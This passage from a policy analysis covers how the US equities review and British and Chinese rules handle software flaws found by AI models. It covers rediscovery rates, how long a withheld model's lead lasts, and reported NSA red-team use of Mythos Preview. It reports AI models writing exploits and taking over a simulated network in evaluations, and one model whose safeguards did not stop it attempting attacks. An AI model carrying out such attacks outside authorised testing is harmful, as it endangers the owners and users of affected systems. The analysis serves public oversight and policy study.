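4. **Discussion.** If agencies disagree, their experts meet within seven business days to seek a consensus or prepare options for the Equities Review Board.
5. **Decision.** The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. An agency that loses the vote may take the dispute to the National Security Council's usual machinery, and the decision becomes final if nobody does.
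6. **Disclosure.** The submitting agency normally tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. It then has to follow up, and the government may take other protective steps if the maker is slow or refuses to act.
7. **Reconsideration.** The board looks again every year at each flaw it has kept, until someone discloses it, it becomes public or another measure removes the danger.

The board has representatives from the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce, Justice (including the FBI) and Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command). Other agencies can join when a flaw affects them. The board meets monthly, or sooner if necessary. A disputed flaw can take 13 business days to reach the board and then wait up to a month for a regular meeting,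 whereas XBOW built its Chrome exploit chain in six days.

The members weigh four groups of considerations. The first and longest concerns defence. It covers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether the maker would issue a patch, and whether enough users would install it to outweigh the harm of revealing the flaw to attackers. The second group concerns the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations, including whether the government has another way to get the same result. The third and fourth concern how the government's relations with industry and with other countries would suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

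The charter does not weight these questions, so two boards could answer them all alike and still reach different decisions. A board can also choose a middle course, in which the government tells certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, limits its own use of it, warns allied governments in secret, or informs the maker indirectly.

### Agreements that take a flaw out of the review

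The largest gap in the charter is its exemption for flaws that foreign or private partners share under a non-disclosure agreement, a memorandum of understanding or other terms that restrict what the government can do with the information. The charter also exempts some sensitive operations. An agency that holds an exempt flaw records it internally and reports it directly to the board's chair. Other members learn only how many exempt flaws each agency has. The detailed rules are in a classified annex.

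This exception lets a seller and an agency settle by contract whether a flaw can be disclosed, a decision the charter otherwise gives to ten departments and agencies. The seller of a non-exclusive exploit has a strong reason to demand secrecy, because it wants to sell the exploit again and a patch would end those sales. An agency that prefers to keep the flaw has little reason to refuse. The charter does not forbid agencies to sign such contracts, and the public cannot tell how many they sign.

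The FBI avoided a review more simply in 2016. After using Azimuth Security's method to unlock the iPhone 5C of one of the San Bernardino attackers, it said it had bought the use of the method but not the technical details, so it did not know enough about any underlying flaw to submit it. The 2010 policy applied then, but the 2017 charter also requires a description of the flaw, so an agency that buys hacking as a service can still avoid a review by not learning what the flaw is.

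Terms set by foreign partners can have a similar effect. If an allied intelligence service finds a flaw, shares it with the NSA and insists on secrecy, the American departments whose systems are at risk might learn of it only as an addition to a count of flaws. This could happen whether the ally reviewed the flaw under its own rules or has no such rules.

Another exception favours disclosure. The government does not have to send a flaw to the board if it intends to disclose the flaw quickly and learned of it from security researchers or the investigation of an attack. Without this exception, a researcher who reported a bug through the government might have to wait while intelligence agencies considered using it.

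### Flaws found with an AI model

The charter predates models that can find flaws, and no published ruling covers how it applies to them, so the answers below are inferences from its text.

An agency that runs a company's model and finds a zero-day probably has to submit it for review. The charter's two tests concern what the government and the maker of the flawed software know, not whether a person or a program found the flaw. The same should apply to a contractor that runs the model for the agency. The question became practical when the NSA got access to Mythos Preview.

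However, an agency's duty to submit a flaw begins only when it determines that the flaw meets the threshold. A model can produce far more reports than experts can check, and many of them may be wrong, as the curl team found. An unchecked report is arguably not yet a vulnerability under the charter. An agency could leave thousands of reports in a queue, examine only those about products it wanted to attack, and submit only the flaws it confirmed. That might comply with the charter's wording while defeating its purpose.

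The agency's contract with the model's developer could also determine whether a flaw is disclosed. If the contract made the model's findings confidential, the agency could claim the exception for private partners. If it instead required the agency to report flaws to the makers of the affected products, disclosure would no longer depend on the board.

The VEP covers only flaws the government knows about, so it does not apply to a flaw that the company finds by itself and keeps from the government. Holding a federal contract should not change this, at least if the company was not searching on the government's behalf. If the company tells the government before it tells the product's maker, the flaw seems to meet both tests and would need a review unless the government meant to pass it on quickly.

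The order in which the company tells people therefore matters a great deal. Once the company reports a flaw to the maker, the flaw counts as publicly known, even if a patch is months away. An agency that learned of it during those months could use it without any equities review. Almost none of the flaws that Anthropic announced in April had a patch yet, so this gap could cover many flaws.

Recent policy has not closed this gap. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, notes that June's executive order on AI, number 14409, sets out how the government should assess models' hacking abilities but provides no process for disclosing the flaws they find. The order's 30-day window encourages developers to give early notice to the government, not to the people who defend the affected systems. The order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies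 can share flaws found by AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The Treasury helps manage Gold Eagle and sits on the Equities Review Board. The rapid-disclosure exception would probably cover most flaws sent to the clearinghouse, but as worded, whether it applies depends on what the government intends to do with them.

### What the published figures leave out

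A 2019 law requires ODNI to give Congress a classified report on the process every year, with an unclassified appendix. The only appendix made public so far, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, is three short paragraphs long. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered from earlier years. The yearly reviews therefore lead to some disclosures, although the agencies may have released those ten because they no longer needed them or expected others to find them.

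Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that Congress receives the number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review, but both are classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 39 disclosed flaws were nearly all the government had or a small fraction. The law also requires the appendix to include how many of the disclosed flaws vendors had patched, but ODNI said the number was unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. This seems inconsistent with the charter, under which the agency that discloses a flaw is expected to check what the vendor does about it.

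In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, and that the other 9% included some that makers had already fixed. If the same rate applied to new submissions in fiscal 2023, the 29 disclosures would imply about 32 submissions, with about three undisclosed. This is a guess, since the percentage came from one agency eight years earlier. But it is consistent with research by Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar, who estimated that the NSA holds only a few dozen flaws, according to Just Security.

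The NSA's spending is harder to reconcile with such a small stockpile. Its 2013 budget for secret purchases would have bought about 250 exploits at the typical price of the time. Some of the money may have gone on more expensive exploits, and patches probably made many purchases useless within a year. Non-disclosure terms may also have kept most of the purchased flaws out of the figures. Kenway and Garcia (2021) concluded in *To Patch or Not to Patch* that the process lacked sufficient accountability, transparency and public trust, and the single appendix published since has done little to change that.

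### Britain's panel and China's reporting rule

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its own equities process in November 2018. It also starts from the position that disclosure is best. Each flaw first goes to a panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends British networks. Cases the panel cannot settle go to an Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the Centre. In exceptional cases the Centre's chief executive can refer the decision to GCHQ's director and then to the foreign secretary. The officials consider how the flaw could be fixed, how much the agencies need it and how much damage others could do with it. They review every retained flaw within 12 months.

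The British process involves fewer civilian departments than the American one, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which represents defensive interests, is part of GCHQ, which also has an interest in using flaws to spy. But the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge independent of GCHQ, oversees the British process, while no judge oversees the VEP. Britain exempts flaws in products that their makers no longer support, flaws in products that are insecure by design, and flaws that a partner has already considered and shared. If two allies each exempt flaws shared by the other, officials in one country may conduct the only review on behalf of both, with less reason to care about the other country's interests.

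China has no published equities review. Since September 2021, its rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules only encourage others to report. Nobody may publish a flaw before a patch is ready without official approval. The rules also ban giving unpublished flaws to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese AI company would therefore probably break the rules if it shared unpublished flaws its model had found with a foreign group like the one Anthropic assembled for Project Glasswing.

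In practice the ministry seems to expect more than the text requires. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. Alibaba Cloud had not made Log4j, and reporting a flaw to the software's maintainer is what the security profession normally recommends.

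Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team. That team gives its partners access, and one partner is a regional office of the Ministry of State Security. This is good evidence that China's spies can see many reports before the public does, but not that they have used any particular report to develop an attack. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese hackers' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the rule's first full year. The timing fits, though several Chinese groups were already sharing an Exchange exploit in early 2021, months before the rule took effect.

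An American agency has to find or buy a flaw before it can argue for keeping it, while Chinese agencies can learn of flaws from the reports that makers must file. China's rule also helps defence by making its companies patch quickly, but no published procedure requires anyone to weigh that benefit against an intelligence service's wish to use the flaw first.

### Reasons to keep flaws and reasons to disclose them

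In a statement released with the 2017 charter, the White House defended keeping some flaws, arguing that the government had to preserve "some select capability" against highly capable opponents whose actions might otherwise go unnoticed. Encryption strengthens the argument because investigators who cannot read messages in transit have to break into the device at one end, and they need flaws to do so. Fortune (2016) reported that some critics of the VEP believe governments must stockpile bugs for this reason, or their intelligence work will run into "quicksand".

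A second reason is that disclosure protects nobody until users install a patch. An article in Lawfare, a journal of law and national security, accepted that the gains from patching usually outweigh the lost intelligence, but argued that disclosing a flaw does net harm unless users install a patch. This concern has grown since an Anthropic model began turning newly disclosed flaws into exploits within hours. A hospital that takes three weeks to install a patch could be in more danger after disclosure than before.

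Slow patching gives only limited support to the case for secrecy. If a target takes months to update its equipment, the agency can keep using a disclosed flaw against it in the meantime, so the agency loses less by disclosing it. The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest when few Americans use the product, a dangerous target depends on it, and nobody else is likely to find the flaw soon.

Most flaws, however, also affect Americans, who use the same phones, browsers and servers as everyone else. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had found a serious flaw in the cryptographic part of Windows 10 and had reported it to Microsoft. Loomis and Scott (2021), in *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*, explain that attackers could have used it to read encrypted web traffic or pass off malware as genuine Microsoft software. An intelligence service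 would have found both uses attractive, but so would its rivals, and every American organisation running Windows 10 was exposed.

Keeping a flaw secret can also fail. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept for its own use, and they harmed governments, companies and individuals around the world. *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Gaudion, 2021) treats the attacks as a central reason for reform. Microsoft had issued a patch before the attacks, so prompt disclosure would not have protected everyone, but it would have given users years instead of weeks to install the patch before criminals had a finished exploit.

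### A review board facing thousands of flaws

Healey and Daniel argued in September 2026 that the US needs to change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations, because AI will soon find many more of them. Their agreement carries some weight because Daniel publicly defended the process from the White House in 2014, while Healey has often criticised the NSA's secrecy. In July, Healey (2026) predicted in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that widespread flaws could again become the main cause of incidents. They were the main cause in January 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm spread and the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week. If he is right, keeping a flaw in a common product secret will do more harm to defenders than it does now.

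Simple arithmetic supports their argument. The government disclosed about three flaws a month in fiscal 2023. By June 2026, Mythos had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to *Policy Pulse*. Most of them did not need a review, because Anthropic was reporting them to the makers. But if agencies used similar models to find a tenth as many each year, the board would face more than 80 at every monthly meeting. If it kept 5% of them secret, by the end of the fifth year it could have 250 old flaws to reconsider annually.

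A larger staff could handle part of the work. So could AI, which can estimate how severe a flaw is and how many products contain it. But judging whether disclosure would reveal an intelligence source or anger an ally requires information that is not in the code.

The board could also decide on whole classes of flaws at once. Just Security discussed an earlier proposal to disclose flaws to companies in bulk, so that they would learn about systematic weaknesses and have more reason to fix them. It objected that bulk disclosure could lead to bulk review, with less scrutiny of each flaw, and that the NSA might not hold enough flaws to fill a batch. AI could easily find enough flaws, but it makes the first objection more serious, because one careless decision could keep hundreds of flaws secret.

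Disclosing almost everything would avoid that danger, and when flaws are abundant, an agency loses less by giving one up because it can soon find another. But makers may be unable to fix so many at once. Reports to the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of flaws, grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to the security firm Rapid7. In April 2026 the US standards agency admitted that its vulnerability database could no longer keep up. Gold Eagle might help organisations decide what to patch first, but experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had promised too much for it.

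The 2017 charter gives an agency seven business days to report a flaw to its maker, which makes sense when there are three a month. With hundreds a month, the board would also have to set an order of disclosure, so that makers received the most dangerous flaws first and did not receive the others faster than anyone could write patches. The government could still use any flaw awaiting disclosure.

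## How long a secret flaw or an exclusive model keeps its value

A government that keeps a flaw secret hopes nobody else will find it. Rediscovery means that someone else independently finds the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens, and their headline figures differ by a factor of two or more.

### Two measurements of rediscovery

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined 207 exploits from a private research group it called BUSBY. The group had worked on them between 2002 and 2016, and RAND treated it as a stand-in for a state's hackers. By March 2016, other people had patched or publicly described the flaws behind 75 of the exploits. BUSBY had disclosed another eight itself, and 66 were still secret in current software. Thirteen were in products that nobody maintained any more, so they would never be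 patched. Developers had removed some of the other 45 by rewriting the code, and the status of the rest was uncertain.

Ablon and Bogart estimated how long flaws stay secret by applying survival analysis, which can account for flaws still secret when a study ends, to 127 exploits with known discovery dates. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. Half lasted at least 5.07 years, but a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half. Neither the type of flaw nor the operating system reliably predicted which exploits would last long, although the sample was too small to rule out such differences.

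The study's best-known figure is that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. Ablon (2017) explained the calculation in conference slides with the same title as the study. At the end of each year, RAND calculated the share of flaws in the stockpile that had become public, then removed those flaws and added the year's new finds. The 5.7% is the median of these yearly shares. The same method gives 0.87% for 90-day periods and 40% for a single 14-year period, so a rediscovery rate means little without its time period.

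Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, searched the bug records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL for serious flaws that two separate parties had reported. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 3.5% for OpenSSL, whose records are patchy. The OpenSSL records list only one finder for Heartbleed, for example, although two teams found it within days of each other. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original report.

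These figures correct the first version, published in July 2017, which relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels. Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. In the revision, Herr and colleagues also dropped their suggestion that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. That estimate depended on guesses about what the NSA holds.

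The remaining gap between the studies has several causes. BUSBY's flaws were good enough for skilled people to build exploits on, and those people often searched by hand. The bug records include many flaws that automatic testing can find, and some that nobody could easily exploit. RAND also followed each flaw for years, while Herr and colleagues could detect duplicates only between the first report and the patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw after it is patched. Their method misses anyone who would have found the flaw later and anyone who found it but told nobody. It also counts some discoveries that were not fully independent, since researchers tend to search code where someone has just found a bug. RAND's sample is closer to what an intelligence agency would buy, while the bug records are a better guide to serious flaws in popular software that many people are searching.

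Neither study measured how often a rival intelligence service finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what matters most to an equities board. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this objection to the RAND study, and Ablon herself called the overlap between such groups "a big unknown". One small clue comes from 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA tools that used five serious flaws. Someone had already caught one of the five in use, and the software's maker had patched it. That is a rate of 20%, but five flaws are far too few to support an estimate, and they may not have been typical.

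### What a yearly rate implies

If others find the same share r of the remaining secret flaws each year, the chance that a flaw is still secret after t years is (1 − r)^t. After three years, that chance is about 84% at RAND's rate of 5.7% and 12.5% at an assumed rate of 50%.

The 5.7% figure is probably too low even for RAND's own data. A constant rate of 5.7% a year would mean an average life of about 17 years, but the study found 6.9. That average implies a rate of about 13.5% a year, which leaves 65% of flaws secret after three years. The figures differ partly because 5.7% is a median, which ignores how high the rate rose in the worst years. The yearly figure also seems to include flaws in abandoned products, which the survival analysis left out.

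| Yearly rediscovery rate | Secret after 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's median) | 99% | 94% | 84% |
| 13.5% (implied by a 6.9-year average life) | 96% | 87% | 65% |
| 21.9% (Android duplicates, treated as a yearly rate) | 94% | 78% | 48% |
| 50% (assumed) | 84% | 50% | 12.5% |

If 50% of flaws are lost each year, a flaw is as likely to last three months as it is to last three years at a loss rate of 5.7%. Exploit chains tend to fail sooner, because every flaw in them has to last. A chain of three flaws has a 65% chance of lasting a year if the annual loss rate is 13.5%, and a 12.5% chance if it is 50%.

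The formula covers only rediscovery, but an exploit can fail for other reasons. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because developers had changed the code, often without noticing the flaw.

### Many searchers with similar models

The formula assumes that the rate never changes, but people find the easy flaws first, so those that remain tend to be harder to find. A quarter of BUSBY's exploits died in the first year and a half, slightly more than a constant rate would predict. An agency might reasonably treat a flaw that has lasted ten years as safer from discovery than a new one, but a new tool can suddenly make that reasoning wrong, as when Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

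The formula also treats each flaw's fate as independent of the others. This assumption fails when many parties run similar models on the same code. If 20 teams each have a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw this year and search in unrelated ways, the chance that at least one finds it is 64%. If they all use the same model in the same way, they will tend to get the same result, with either most of them finding the flaw or most of them missing it. An agency that found the flaw with that model should consider it much more likely that most of the teams will find it than that most will miss it, because the model is known to be capable of finding it.

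Models do not give the same answer every time, so another team may miss a flaw that the agency has found, but this gives the agency only a little protection. If a model finds a particular flaw in one run out of a thousand, another team that makes a thousand runs has a 63% chance of finding it. With five such teams, the chance that at least one finds it is over 99%. At the price of Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD, all five searches would together cost under $100,000. These odds apply only to software that several well-equipped teams choose to examine, so a flaw in an obscure industrial controller could still stay secret for years.

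The older rediscovery rates should therefore be a reasonable guide to how long a flaw found with a withheld model stays secret, but only while nobody else has a comparable model. Once others get one, the risk of rediscovery should rise sharply for many of the agency's flaws at the same time. A stockpile that had been losing one flaw a year could then lose half its contents in a few months.

### Disclose sooner or attack sooner

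Faster rediscovery weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because the agency can expect fewer months of use from each one and the public faces a greater danger that somebody else is exploiting it. It also makes the American board's annual review of retained flaws seem slow. At an annual rediscovery rate of 5.7%, others would find about one in eighteen retained flaws before the board first reconsidered them. At 50%, they would find half.

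If a flaw will probably be gone within months, an agency also has more reason to use it now on many targets than to save it for a future crisis. Several Chinese groups did roughly this with the Exchange flaw in 2021. Ablon and Bogart advised planners to count on a specific zero-day only for short-term operations.

An attacker who uses an exploit to break into a computer can leave behind an implant, which is software that keeps the access open. Patching the flaw stops new break-ins but does not remove the implant, so an agency that uses a flaw for two weeks and then reports it could keep its access for years. A rule that allowed agencies to use flaws briefly before disclosing them would therefore protect the public from criminals better than it would restrain the agencies.

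Public data from 2026 show that flaws are being found much faster, but the evidence on attacks is mixed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study with authors from the US standards agency, analysed more than 300,000 public vulnerability records covering a decade. It found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and that reports of severe bugs at least ten years old in widely used code became several times as common. The time from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably.

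Other sources report that exploitation is speeding up. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) cited figures from VulnCheck, a firm that tracks exploited flaws. The average time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of both discovery and exploitation. Healey reports by far the largest drop, with the time between disclosure and first confirmed exploitation falling from ten months to three hours in five years.

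These figures cannot all describe the same thing. An average can stay almost the same while the fastest attacks become much faster, and Healey does not explain whether three hours is an average, a median or something else. The broad records are the better guide to a typical flaw, and they suggest a modest acceleration at most. The fastest attackers matter more when the target is valuable, and Healey's figure is plausible for them because models can write exploits within hours.

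VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws it attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. This suggests that a flaw found with AI is no more likely to be exploited than any other, but if the total number of flaws doubles and the share stays constant, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. The evidence is also early, because Project Glasswing began in April and similar programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so none ran for the whole half-year. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 206 flaws in June, a record at the time, and 622 in July.

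All these statistics start when a flaw becomes public, so they are weak evidence about flaws that a government is hiding. The surge in old, severe bugs is more useful because a stockpile might have held flaws of that kind for years. It also helps show whether the assumed 50% is realistic. The underlying risk would have to rise almost fivefold for the annual rate to go from 13.5% to 50%, and "several times as common" is in that range. However, the flaws that surfaced first may have been easier to find than those an intelligence service keeps, so the 50% figure is reasonable as a warning but can't yet be treated as an estimate.

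### How soon others caught up with Mythos Preview

How soon others matched Mythos Preview depends on the task. In finding flaws, its lead was short or may never have existed. Lbath and colleagues rated AI systems by how much of the work a human still had to do, and found that by October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, agents could discover, confirm and patch real flaws without human help. Within months, open-weight models, which anyone may download, could discover and confirm flaws with similar independence. This fits curl's experience with earlier AI tools.

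The gap between models was smaller for attacking whole networks than for writing exploits. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and a week later the institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished a 32-step network, apparently the same one, once in ten attempts. An expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish one success from three, so on this test a freely downloadable model was arguably close to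 Mythos Preview after three and a half months. But by then the strongest closed models were finishing six or seven times in ten.

Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. The assessors gave it 41 recent flaws in the JavaScript part of Chrome. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, which lets the attacker run any program. The best closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's overall score on the test was 32%, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model, so open-weight models were still far behind closed ones, but the gap was shrinking.

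The assessors had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Woodward and Rogoyski rightly warn that ordinary customers do not get models without safeguards. An intelligence agency with privileged access might, so this is the right comparison for judging what a state could gain. The distinction hardly matters for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

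In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind overall on cyber (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That dates the gap to March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The estimate also agrees with the lower end of Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months. American rivals were faster. By August, XBOW's experts had built their Chrome exploit chain with a public OpenAI model.

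The evidence therefore suggests a lead of perhaps four months over a rival American company and at least six months over models that anyone can download. The lead was shorter for finding flaws and longer for turning them into reliable exploits. These estimates do not cover the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep in-house, which outsiders cannot test.

### The model and the software around it

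Some researchers doubt that models are the right thing to compare. A model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, divides up the task and checks the results. Riegler and colleagues argue that offensive ability comes from the whole system, so restricting the model alone is not enough.

The experiment used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the size of Kimi K3. The researchers combined it with pattern-matching rules, a hand-made collection of exploits and a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs. The complete system found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the hand-made parts, the model pointed to the correct line of code for two of the flaws but did not confirm any of the nine by causing a crash.

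This shows that a good harness can make a weak model look capable, but people supplied most of the skill and also planted the flaws. The AgentFlow experiment is more relevant to a state. Riegler and colleagues report that software redesigned the harness around a mid-sized open-weight model, and the system then searched a real web browser for flaws. It found ten that were previously unknown, which the browser's maker confirmed. Two were critical and let an attacker escape the sandbox. The search used 192 processors for a week, which any serious intelligence service could afford.

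Riegler and colleagues also cite a public ranking in which one model solved between 20% and 80% of the same tasks, depending on the harness. But changing the model can also make a large difference. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview did far better than its predecessor.

These results are encouraging for a state that cannot get a withheld model. It can download an open-weight model, hire engineers to build a good harness around it, and close part of the gap. But a state that has the withheld model can build a good harness too, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the gap would then close. The harness matters most for how long a lead lasts, because rivals do not have to wait for a model as good as Mythos Preview. A somewhat weaker model with better software around it may be enough for many targets.

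### What a few months are worth

Suppose an agency has a six-month lead, and flaws are rediscovered at a rate of 13.5% a year during the lead and 50% a year afterwards. Of 100 flaws that the agency found on the first day and kept, about 93 would still be secret after six months, 66 after a year and 16 after three years. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that the lead produces a temporary surplus of exploits rather than a lasting stockpile. Most of the value would go to an agency that already knew its targets and had people ready to test exploits and plant implants, while one that spent the six months negotiating access and hiring staff would gain very little.

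Some flaws would stay usable longer than others. As Glasswing partners, Microsoft, Google and Apple could run Mythos Preview on their own products, so an agency using the model to find flaws in Windows or Chrome would be competing with the companies best placed to fix them. Flaws would probably last longer if no partner was checking the software or if finding them took many expensive runs.

A head start helps defenders only as much as they can patch before it ends. Software makers commonly get 90 days to produce a fix, and organisations take 243 days on average to install one, according to Healey. The total of about 11 months is much longer than an exclusive model's lead over open-weight models. Even in large companies, an update for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to research cited by Lbath and colleagues.

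These averages hide large differences between users. Chrome updates itself, so a fix can protect most of its users within weeks, and six months is a generous head start. Many smaller organisations patch much more slowly. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They call organisations that lag behind "trailing-edge organizations" and expect AI to make attacking them worthwhile for the first time. Early discovery could even harm these organisations if the patch reveals the flaw long before they install it.

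An agency can keep renewing its lead, however, if it gets each new withheld model as the developer finishes it. It can then stay several months ahead of everyone else for as long as the developer does, and it can replace the exploits it loses. A state should therefore be willing to pay much more for continuing access to a company's newest models than for a copy of any one of them. A thief who copies the weights once, or a government that seizes a model but drives away the people who would have built the next one, gets a capability that immediately starts to lose value.

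## What intelligence agencies do with withheld models, and who oversees it

The US National Security Agency is well placed to benefit from a short lead, because it already has foreign targets and people trained to break into them. It also protects American military and classified networks, so it can use a model such as Mythos Preview for defence as well as attack. Almost everything the public knows about its use of the model comes from unnamed officials. The evidence is fairly good for defensive testing and much weaker for operations against other countries.

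### The NSA and Mythos

Named officials have confirmed very little. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a public event in August that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which models the agency already used, or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in June that the agency's director had told him what Mythos did to classified systems. His remark is the closest to on-the-record confirmation that the NSA has used the model.

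The other details are reported but unconfirmed. In April two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and one said its use was spreading within the Defense Department (Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). Axios could not establish what the NSA was using it for. According to the website Claw Times, Bloomberg reported on 30 April that the agency was comparing the model with its own tools for finding flaws and that officials were "impressed by its speed and efficiency". Curry (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the NSA tried the model on its own systems first and then began testing Microsoft's.

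In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping its staff use Mythos and adapt it to specialised tasks. The newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. The sources did not know whether the engineers had helped with any live operation, according to the Tom's Hardware article *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

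Summaries of that report differ on whether the NSA was already using Mythos for offensive operations, as Tom's Hardware wrote, or had begun to explore doing so, as Curry wrote. Curry's version fits better with an August report in The New York Times, in which current and former officials called the NSA's use experimental. They said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Finding such a weakness is a step towards a break-in, but an agency can do it without breaking in.

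The NSA has probably found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, since others have done so with the same model. Mozilla patched 271 Firefox flaws with its help, according to TechRepublic, which published Curry's article. No public evidence shows what the NSA did with any flaws it found, and the presence of engineers does not prove that Mythos has been used to carry out an attack. But even a truthful denial would mean little, because a human operator could use an exploit weeks after the model wrote it.

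In September, the NSA was planning to start reorganising in October around five mission centres, including ones for AI, China and cyber (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*).

### The test on classified systems

The most dramatic claim about Mythos came from Warner, who said that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him the model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. The Economist repeated the remark, and many people online took it to mean that Mythos had broken into America's best-protected networks from outside.

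A US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that the official described the work as part of a red-teaming effort, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own systems to find flaws it can fix. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, also cited a US official who described a red-team test rather than an outside breach.

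The correction matters because a red team often starts with access or information that a foreign spy would have to obtain. It may have an ordinary user's account, a map of the network or a connection inside a building closed to outsiders. The public does not know what the testers started with in this case, how many systems they tried or what counted as breaking in. There is also no published figure for how long skilled people would have needed on the same systems, so the comparison between hours and weeks rests on Warner's memory of a conversation.

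However, the official did not deny that Mythos found serious weaknesses. The Associated Press reported that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*, 2026). That is believable, given the model's earlier success against a simulated company network. The episode is decent evidence that Mythos speeds up authorised testing, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model could enter a classified network from the internet.

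### CISA's late start and Britain's route

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian federal agencies, banks and power plants, and it has no foreign spying mission. It did not have access to Mythos in April, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model. The NSA was already using Mythos, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, was reportedly testing it (Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*).

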